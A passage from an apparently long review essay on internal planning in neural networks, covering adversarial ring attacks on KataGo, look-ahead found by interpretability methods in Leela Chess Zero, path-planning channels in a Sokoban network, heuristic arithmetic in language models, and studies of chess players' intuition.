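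The defence still made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending, so finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computation might make the defence more effective. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo relative to the original KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

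Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might learn local rules that fail on large groups because it spreads information point by point. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches and, like Leela's transformers, can connect distant patches directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it reached roughly top human level with 32,768 simulations per move. The original adversary had never trained against this transformer but still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations per move.

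In one 11×11 position where Black was winning, the transformer with 512 simulations estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The small board makes it less likely that the transformer had too few layers to follow the ring, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They think self-play may be the shared cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little chance to learn how to attack a ring.

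### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's developers have since moved to larger networks and then to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. These results are encouraging, but they don't come from a test against a newly trained adversary. The earlier transformer failed, so the new design may not fix the problem either.

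In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Shin received a two-stone handicap in the deciding game and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes that game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, so it looks like ordinary strong play with a head start and provides little evidence about rings.

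### Heuristics, imitation and look-ahead

The ring results are good evidence that these networks use a heuristic to judge whether groups are safe. The error follows the shape of the group, appears in different architectures, and disappears when one stone breaks the ring. In the transformer experiment, the network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger. We would expect this if training reinforced a rule that works in almost every normal game.

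It's less clear that the network failed to copy the search. In ring positions, KataGo's search usually makes the same mistake as the raw network, so a perfect copy of the search would lose too. Self-play does little to correct this, because the search uses the network's own values to produce the training targets. Game results could correct those values, but only if one of the players could capture the ring. The passing attack is better evidence of a gap between the network and the search, because a few dozen simulations were enough to stop it.

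These losses also don't show that the network can't look ahead. KataGo lost 97% of its games with 4,096 simulations per move, even though its search program looks ahead. A network that looked ahead internally could fail in the same way if it evaluated the resulting positions by the same faulty rule. It might also look ahead in a tactical fight but use a quick rule for a large group that seems settled.

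Human players have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by playing a million practice games against a professional whose play never changes. The adversary could do this because KataGo was kept fixed. A person would probably also change tactics after losing a few rings. Still, a novice would avoid the mistake KataGo makes, and KataGo's wins against professionals did not reveal it. Wu had known for a couple of years that Go programs often misjudged rings, but nobody seems to have known that an opponent could reliably force these errors until Wang and colleagues trained an adversary.

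## Inside Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead found and overridden

Ratings and lost games only reflect the moves a network chose, so researchers have also examined the insides of networks for evidence of look-ahead, most thoroughly in one from Leela Chess Zero.

The network is a 15-layer transformer. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the square's *activations*, much as a language model does for each word or piece of a word. Every layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, that determine how much information one square takes from the other. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

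This network is an apprentice to an earlier Leela network's search. As Jenner and colleagues explain, it learned from games that the earlier network had played with tree search. Its policy learned to match the search's visit counts.

### What probes find in AlphaZero

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, without changing the network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero's chess network. Each probe could only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Some probes predicted terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written scoring formula, such as material and king safety. Others predicted more specific facts, such as whether the opponent was threatening mate in one.

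For many of these concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network. They improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and their accuracy usually levelled off halfway through the network's layers. AlphaZero therefore learned to represent many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

Some errors hinted at look-ahead in AlphaZero. They came from a probe that used its activations to predict Stockfish's total score. The largest errors included 12 positions that the probe scored too favourably for White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula, like Shannon's, doesn't work out the captures that come next, whereas AlphaZero's activations seem to have reflected the queen's capture. But a rule that recognizes an attacked queen would cause the same errors without any look-ahead.

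Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They ran the network on positions from lines of play that its search preferred and lines it rejected, and looked for activation patterns that were stronger along the preferred lines. They kept patterns that helped another network learn and that human games seemed to lack. Four grandmasters then studied puzzles illustrating these patterns and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that the method finds only linear patterns and only one concept per plan. The method also gives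 the network the later positions, so it doesn't test whether the network represents future moves from the current position alone.

### The knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues did test this. Many chess positions don't require calculation, so they selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. (A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the solver's second.) They discarded a puzzle if a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if the main network gave any of them less than 50%. They also kept only puzzles where the tiny network predicted the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

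In one of them, White wins like this:

| Move | Player | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | The knight goes to g6, where a pawn can take it |
| 2 | Black | The pawn takes the knight, the only reply |
| 3 | White | The rook goes from d4 to h4, checkmate |

The first move gives away a knight, and only the third justifies it. If the network looks ahead, it should already hold information about the rook's move when it chooses the first. Since the network scores moves from the activations on their squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store this information on h4.

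They tested the guess with *activation patching*, which takes three runs of the network:

1. Run it on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" copy of the puzzle, with one small change that spoils the right move. In the example the change is on h6, on the file where the rook would give mate.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace one square's activations with those from the corrupted run.

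If the right move becomes less likely in the third run, the network was relying on information stored on that square in that layer. A crude corruption, such as letting an enemy pawn attack the knight's landing square, would also affect simple heuristics. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that strongly affected the main network but barely affected the tiny one.

They measured effects in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. In the example, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The same pattern appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the corrupted square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each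 puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

### From the third move back to the first

Information about h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect, and its strongest connection often ran from the third move's landing square to the first's. They then *ablated* the weight on this connection, meaning they set it to zero, which reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

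Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and blocked information flowing out of its landing square. In the g6 example, this would mean cutting h4's outgoing connections in the rook heads, except the one back to d4, where the rook starts. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

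Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It receives the first move's landing square $t_1$ and gives every square $y$ a score,

$$\text{score}(y)=(U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}),$$

where $h_y$ stands for the activations on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns. An attention head computes its weights in a similar way. On puzzles it hadn't trained on, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12.

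A flexible enough probe could score well by learning to solve the puzzles itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. The random network still passes on the board position in scrambled form, but the probe's accuracy was only 15%. The probe on the trained network might still work out the third move from facts about the current position, such as which squares a rook attacks, because training makes these facts easier to read. The patching and ablation results are therefore better evidence of look-ahead, because they show that the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the third move's square.

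### How much depends on the kind of position

The selection of puzzles favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where removing the key connection in L12H12 mattered less than removing the other 4,095 connections.

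Cruz sorted the puzzles by numbering their landing squares in order of appearance. The g6 puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn land on the same square and the rook on a new one. L12H12 matters most in this group. In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. The network therefore doesn't seem to use the same look-ahead procedure in every position.

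But the network does seem to reuse mechanisms at different depths. In a 11223 puzzle, the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the 112 pattern two moves later, and patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect. In a 11233 puzzle, they don't repeat the pattern, and the effect almost disappears. A store of memorized three-move tricks wouldn't obviously produce this regularity. The seventh move, the solver's fourth, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe predicts it only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

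A player who calculates has to consider the opponent's reply, but neither study found much effect from patching activations at the reply's destination square when that square differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing it wouldn't make the first move look worse. Cruz used probes to decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but nobody has shown how the network uses this information.

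### One line or several

To test whether the network compares lines of play, as a search does, Cruz used puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move also had to lead to a clear continuation. Cruz excluded puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate and those where the two lines shared important squares. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met the conditions.

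Suppose the two lines are A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did the same. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

The network therefore keeps track of later moves in at least two lines, but the experiments don't show that it compares where those lines lead. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so weakening the support for B makes A more likely. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same result. Search also involves assuming the best reply at each step and passing the resulting values back, which these experiments didn't test for. They do show look-ahead, at least in these tactical puzzles, but Cruz acknowledges that they can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

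### Right moves that never reach the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves, while Sandmann and colleagues studied ones that it gets wrong after apparently finding the answer. They used the *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer, by passing that layer's activations directly to the part of the network that scores moves. Leela's network rescales its activations after every step, so they kept the later layers' rescaling but removed everything else those layers add.

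The lens makes it possible to play chess using the moves each layer favours. Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, stays about the same until layer 10, and then rises sharply. The kind of move favoured also changes. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a queen check that loses the queen, layer 12 favours a quiet rook move, and the final output is the correct knight sacrifice.

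In other puzzles, the right move has the highest probability in a middle layer but becomes less likely than another move in a later layer. Here are the probabilities in two of these *forgotten puzzles*. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| After layer | Puzzle 1: queen takes on f1 (mates in two) | Puzzle 1: queen retreats to c8 | Puzzle 2: rook sacrifice (wins the queen) | Puzzle 2: king steps to f1 |
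|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 0.02% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.04% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.07% | 81% | 6% |
| 13 | 31% | 2% | 51% | 30% |
| 14 (output) | 6% | 37% | 32% | 53% |

Sandmann and colleagues filtered puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The filtering favours sacrifices, so a fairer comparison comes from an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, where 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. Other Leela networks also forget solutions.

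The network's value estimate is much more accurate once the right move is on the board. In the second puzzle, it gives a 20% chance of winning before the move, 99.5% after the rook sacrifice, and 0.9% after the king move that the policy prefers. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average estimate rises from 22% before the solution to 76% after it. The right move leads in some layers, but the value estimate mostly misses the win until that move is played, so the network as a whole has not detected the win and then discarded it.

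### Does the look-ahead still work?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square matters in the middle layers, and removing the key connection in L12H12 lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe reaches 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that difference comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on random networks also do worse on the forgotten ones.

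These results show that look-ahead is present, but the middle layers may have found the right move in some other way. In the second puzzle above, the rook sacrifice is also a capture with check, and it already had a probability of 53% after layer 0. That looks more like a general preference for captures than calculation. Many of the solutions are captures or checks, so layers that favour such moves will sometimes be right by chance.

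To find out how often the right move depended on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led at layer 13. Removing the key connection in L12H12 made the right move lose its lead in 30% of them, compared with 10% when they removed all the head's other connections instead. Removing both the key connection and the corresponding one in a second head raised the figure to 44%. These figures are minimums because the information can take other routes. They show that the network often calculates a solution and then drops it, but not that this happened in most forgotten puzzles.

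### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly. They used terms from Stockfish 8's formula to measure this. If $c(s)$ is the formula's score for, say, king safety in position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, a layer's preference for king safety is

$$\Delta c=\sum_m \pi(m)\,[\,c(s_m)-c(s)\,],$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the move. The early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

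This shift could be harmless, so the researchers tested the effect of counteracting it. From 10,000 ordinary positions, they calculated the change in activations that would most increase how strongly the network responds to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13, by the same amount on every square. On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and lost 129 that it had solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, which had not been used to choose the setting. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

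This is good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting. It is weaker evidence that steering only keeps later layers from overriding a solution already found, because with steering the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggression would help with both the forgotten puzzles and the never-solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that a bias towards captures, checks and other forcing moves explains only part of steering's effect. They don't have a detailed account of how the network implements its caution.

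In ordinary play, the last layer makes the complete network about 600 Elo stronger than the player at layer 13. That player also finds the right first move in only 77% of the puzzles that the complete network solves. The late adjustments that reject winning sacrifices presumably reject many more losing ones.

### What the search would have answered

The network was trained to match a search, so it might have favored the quiet move because the search did. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings that had generated the network's training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The network gave the right move an average probability of 17%.

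In these positions, the network is a poor copy of its expert, even though its look-ahead often works. A wrong training target can't explain the errors. The puzzle positions almost certainly never came up in training, and cautious play that suits ordinary games seems to have carried over to positions where it is wrong. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of solved ones, the policy at layer 13 was closer to the search's answer, as measured by the training loss, than the final output was.

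When the search is on, it corrects most of these errors. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move:

| Positions searched | Using the network's normal policy | Using the policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The normal policy scores zero by definition, since these are puzzles it gets wrong. The search recovers because the value estimate becomes accurate as soon as the search tries the right move, so the policy's bias toward cautious moves mainly delays finding it.

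## Planning that arises without a search teacher: Sokoban

Leela's network learned from a tree search, so its look-ahead might be a by-product of imitating one. Researchers have also studied networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with no search to imitate.

### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided the square behind it is free. The player can't pull. In this level, `#` is a wall, `P` the player, `B` a box and `T` a target:

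```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  B  .  T  #
#  .  P  .  .  #
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

Moving left, up, right and right solves the puzzle. Moving up first makes it unsolvable, because the box ends up against the top wall and the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back down. The standard research levels have four boxes in an 8×8 space, so an early push can block a route that another box needs much later.

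Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a *DRC* (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on these levels. Each of its three layers keeps a memory grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, for nine steps of computation, and carries its memory over to the next move. Training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each move. As in REINFORCE, actions that turned out better than expected became more likely. The network had no built-in model of the game and was given no examples of search.

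The DRC solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps of training, while a network designed to plan by imagining outcomes with a learned model solved 84%. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training. Search still helped on the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in 10 hours.

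### Thinking time and pacing

Programs that search usually do better with more time. Guez and colleagues tested whether their trained network did too by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept computing. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. In the levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

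They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. Most of these loops begin in the first five moves. The researchers' explanation is that pacing gives the network more time to compute before a push it can't undo, and they tested this in several ways:

- Six forced idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When they replaced each loop with the same number of idle steps, the player followed its original route for at least 30 more moves in at least 60% of levels.
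- When they made idling cheaper than walking during training, the networks idled more, while the total time spent looping or idling stayed about the same.

Some loops may still be accidental, but aimless wandering wouldn't explain why idle steps can replace most of them.

### Finding the plan

Complicated heuristics might also benefit from extra time, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a DRC in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to choose what to do.

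They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and read only the network's memory of that one square, yet it did far better than probes given the visible board. The predicted directions often joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the network stood still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

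To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. These levels were simple and handmade. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked. Changes that would trap the box tended to fail.

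The plans extend far ahead. The box-push probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. In Leela's network, evidence of look-ahead almost disappears by the seventh move, though chess, unlike Sokoban, requires planning around an opponent.

Bush and colleagues also observed how the plans formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and changed when they ran into obstacles. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends of a problem until the two parts meet. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. Du and Chung had divided the original study into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.3 of them on average, but not the bidirectional planning. The agents had no web access, but the study might have been in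 their underlying models' training data, so this is weak as an independent replication.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the DRC compares the values of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found a mechanism that does select between paths.

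The DRC's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these store planned movements, and called them *path channels*. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

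The network builds a path with *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how a square's new value depends on the values around it:

1. *Start.* Kernels that read the board activate path channels beside boxes and targets. In the level above, this would mark "push right" on the box's square and on the square to the left of the target.
2. *Extend.* Other kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so paths turn mainly when they can't go straight on.
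3. *Stop.* Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which keep a path from running through them.
4. *Prune.* If a path hits a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative value back along it. The path fades and an alternative can grow.
5. *Compete.* Where short-term paths lead in different directions from the same square, each weakens the others until the strongest is left.

Further channels work out how the player must walk to make these pushes, and extract the next step.

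In one 20×20 level, the path growing back from the target went past the correct turning and ended at a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, the path faded, and one that took the correct turning replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was collapsing. This prevented the collapse in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

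They also tested the path channels by erasing the information those channels carried over from one step to the next, so the channels could still respond to the current board but could no longer store a plan.

| Channels erased | Number of channels | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

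The middle row shows that the difference isn't just due to erasing more channels. The last row shows that the other channels do matter somewhat.

The researchers also tested the network on much larger boards. The final layers of the DRC accept only a 10×10 board, so they replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the network's memory. The network then solved the 20×20 level described above but failed on a 40×40 version, because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the account of the kernels is right, strengthening them should help, and multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 did let the network solve the 40×40 level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting.) So the network had learned a procedure that works on boards much larger than those it trained on, although it needed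 this adjustment for the 40×40 level.

Training penalized every step, but the path channels don't seem to record a path's length. The path that connects first usually wins, and that is normally the shorter one because paths grow at a limited speed. When the researchers gave a 13-step route a head start, so that it and a 7-step route each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. They argue that the DRC is therefore a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ slightly from its training reward. FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the earlier study, is more cautious and says it isn't clear that the network will behave as a utility maximizer. The experiments support the narrower claim that the network compares routes by a learned standard that only approximates the reward.

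The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Their account doesn't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Models trained without a search teacher don't always learn an orderly procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", where they had expected either a general method, like the column subtraction that children learn, or memorized answers.

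Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. These patterns are crude, but together they can identify an answer. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns.

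In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules compensated for much of the loss. In checkpoints of another model, Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

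Other researchers interpret similar models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models represent numbers on a helix, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles like the hands of a clock, which would be a real algorithm. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to one part of the 10-circle would look like a rule about last digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the question as open.

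Some of the small rules also apply across problem formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models use a shared core of arithmetic heuristic neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

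### What the teacher and the repetition contribute

The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan without a search to imitate. Look-ahead in Leela's network is therefore not evidence that it copied its teacher's search procedure. Either imitation or trial and error can favour internal planning if planning is an effective way to get the right answer.

The networks that play Sokoban and those that do short sums also differ in size, architecture and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. Sokoban may produce planning because early mistakes are permanent, whereas a short sum can be answered by adding up hints. Language models sometimes plan as well. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some Qwen-3 models represent a coming word such as "accountant" before they write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with model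 size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

Repeated computation seems to help, since the DRC's plans improve with each round, even in rounds added after training. Repeating the same layers within a move isn't strictly necessary. On medium-difficulty levels, a DRC with nine different layers eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for the one that runs three layers three times. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with no memory between moves. Guez and colleagues' best network of that kind solved 96% of ordinary levels, slightly fewer than the DRC.

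This evidence comes from small networks. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, about 1% of the number in Leela's network. Apart from some evidence from a simplified Pac-Man, the evidence also comes from a single game, which has no opponent, no randomness, and a board that maps neatly onto the network's memory. Training the same network with and without a search to imitate, then comparing the mechanisms inside, would test the teacher's role more directly. Guez and colleagues trained some DRCs to imitate an expert, but they measured only how well these networks generalized to new levels.

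## What chess players show about search turning into intuition

Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration with an analogy to human learning. They wrote that people studying a board game use intuition to pick out the lines worth calculating, and that repeated deep study gradually improves this intuition. The network corresponds to intuition and the tree search to calculation. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1940s and have good evidence that intuition guides calculation. They have much less evidence that calculation turns into intuition, the step that corresponds to distillation.

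### Two kinds of thinking

The analogy comes from *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into two types. Anthony and colleagues use the popular version, in which "System 1" is fast, unconscious and automatic and "System 2" is slow, conscious and rule-based. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the theory but reject defining the two types by lists of features. For them, a Type 1 process runs by itself once triggered and doesn't need *working memory*, the small store of information a person is using. A Type 2 process needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, which requires keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. The two types often differ in speed and consciousness, but those differences don't define them. On their account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 processes sometimes change.

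A single thought can have features of both System 1 and System 2, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, relays an observation by the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh that the first answer is both uncontrollable and intentional. It is uncontrollable because no experiment has found a way to make people think of a different one, and intentional because it only occurs to people who are trying to solve the problem. The popular lists put uncontrollable processes in System 1 and intentional ones in System 2.

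Melnikoff and Bargh's general criticism, summarized in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), is that nobody has shown that consciousness, intention, efficiency and control occur together in two clusters. They want psychologists to abandon the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues reply in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that current theorists have already given up the clusters and that a single defining difference is enough. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a feature that correlates with no others predicts nothing, and they quote passages in which the defenders still describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding.

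The criticism is strong against the popular version, but the narrower version makes at least one prediction. A second task that fills working memory should disrupt Type 2 thinking but not Type 1 thinking.

Game programs fit the narrower version fairly well. Tree search keeps hypothetical positions separate from the real board, while the raw network produces its output automatically in a fixed number of steps. But Leela's network represents future moves within a single forward pass, so it does something like hypothetical thinking quickly and automatically.

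### Patterns that suggest moves

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Gobet summarizes the results in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. World-class players turned to the promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, though they did not consider many more moves. De Groot remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Thinking aloud reveals which moves players calculate, but it is a poor way to find out why those moves occurred to them.

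William Chase and Herbert Simon studied that question in 1973 by testing memory. They showed each position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. (Later studies with more players found that a small advantage remains.) The master's advantage therefore came from remembering familiar arrangements of pieces, which Chase and Simon called *chunks*, rather than from an unusually good general memory.

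Chunks could explain how masters find good moves as well as how they remember positions. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes chunks as cues associated with possible moves, so a master who recognizes one can usually find a good move with only moderate look-ahead. The masters in its experiments used substantially larger chunks than the master studied in 1973. To explain this, Gobet and Simon proposed that common chunks grow into *templates*, larger structures with room for details that vary between positions.

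Chase and Simon thought that players also use recognition while calculating. A player imagines a move and recognizes patterns in the resulting position, and these patterns suggest the next move to imagine. The closest parallel between chess players and these programs is that AlphaGo Zero's search does much the same when it runs the network on every new position it reaches.

Better pattern recognition can make a search either deeper or shallower. Gobet built a computer model of chess players, called SEARCH, that includes both effects. Patterns suggest moves, which helps the player look further, but they also provide confident evaluations that make looking further unnecessary. In simulations the deepening effect is larger, and average depth rises with skill, as it does in data from real players. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, templates propose 62% of the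 moves, chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. These percentages describe the model, and nobody has measured them in people.

### Chess with little time

Researchers can't switch off a person's search, but they can study games that leave little time for it. In 1996, Gobet and Simon studied matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He performed only about 100 Elo points below his normal rating, and Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than look-ahead to play at this level. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2,682, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points.

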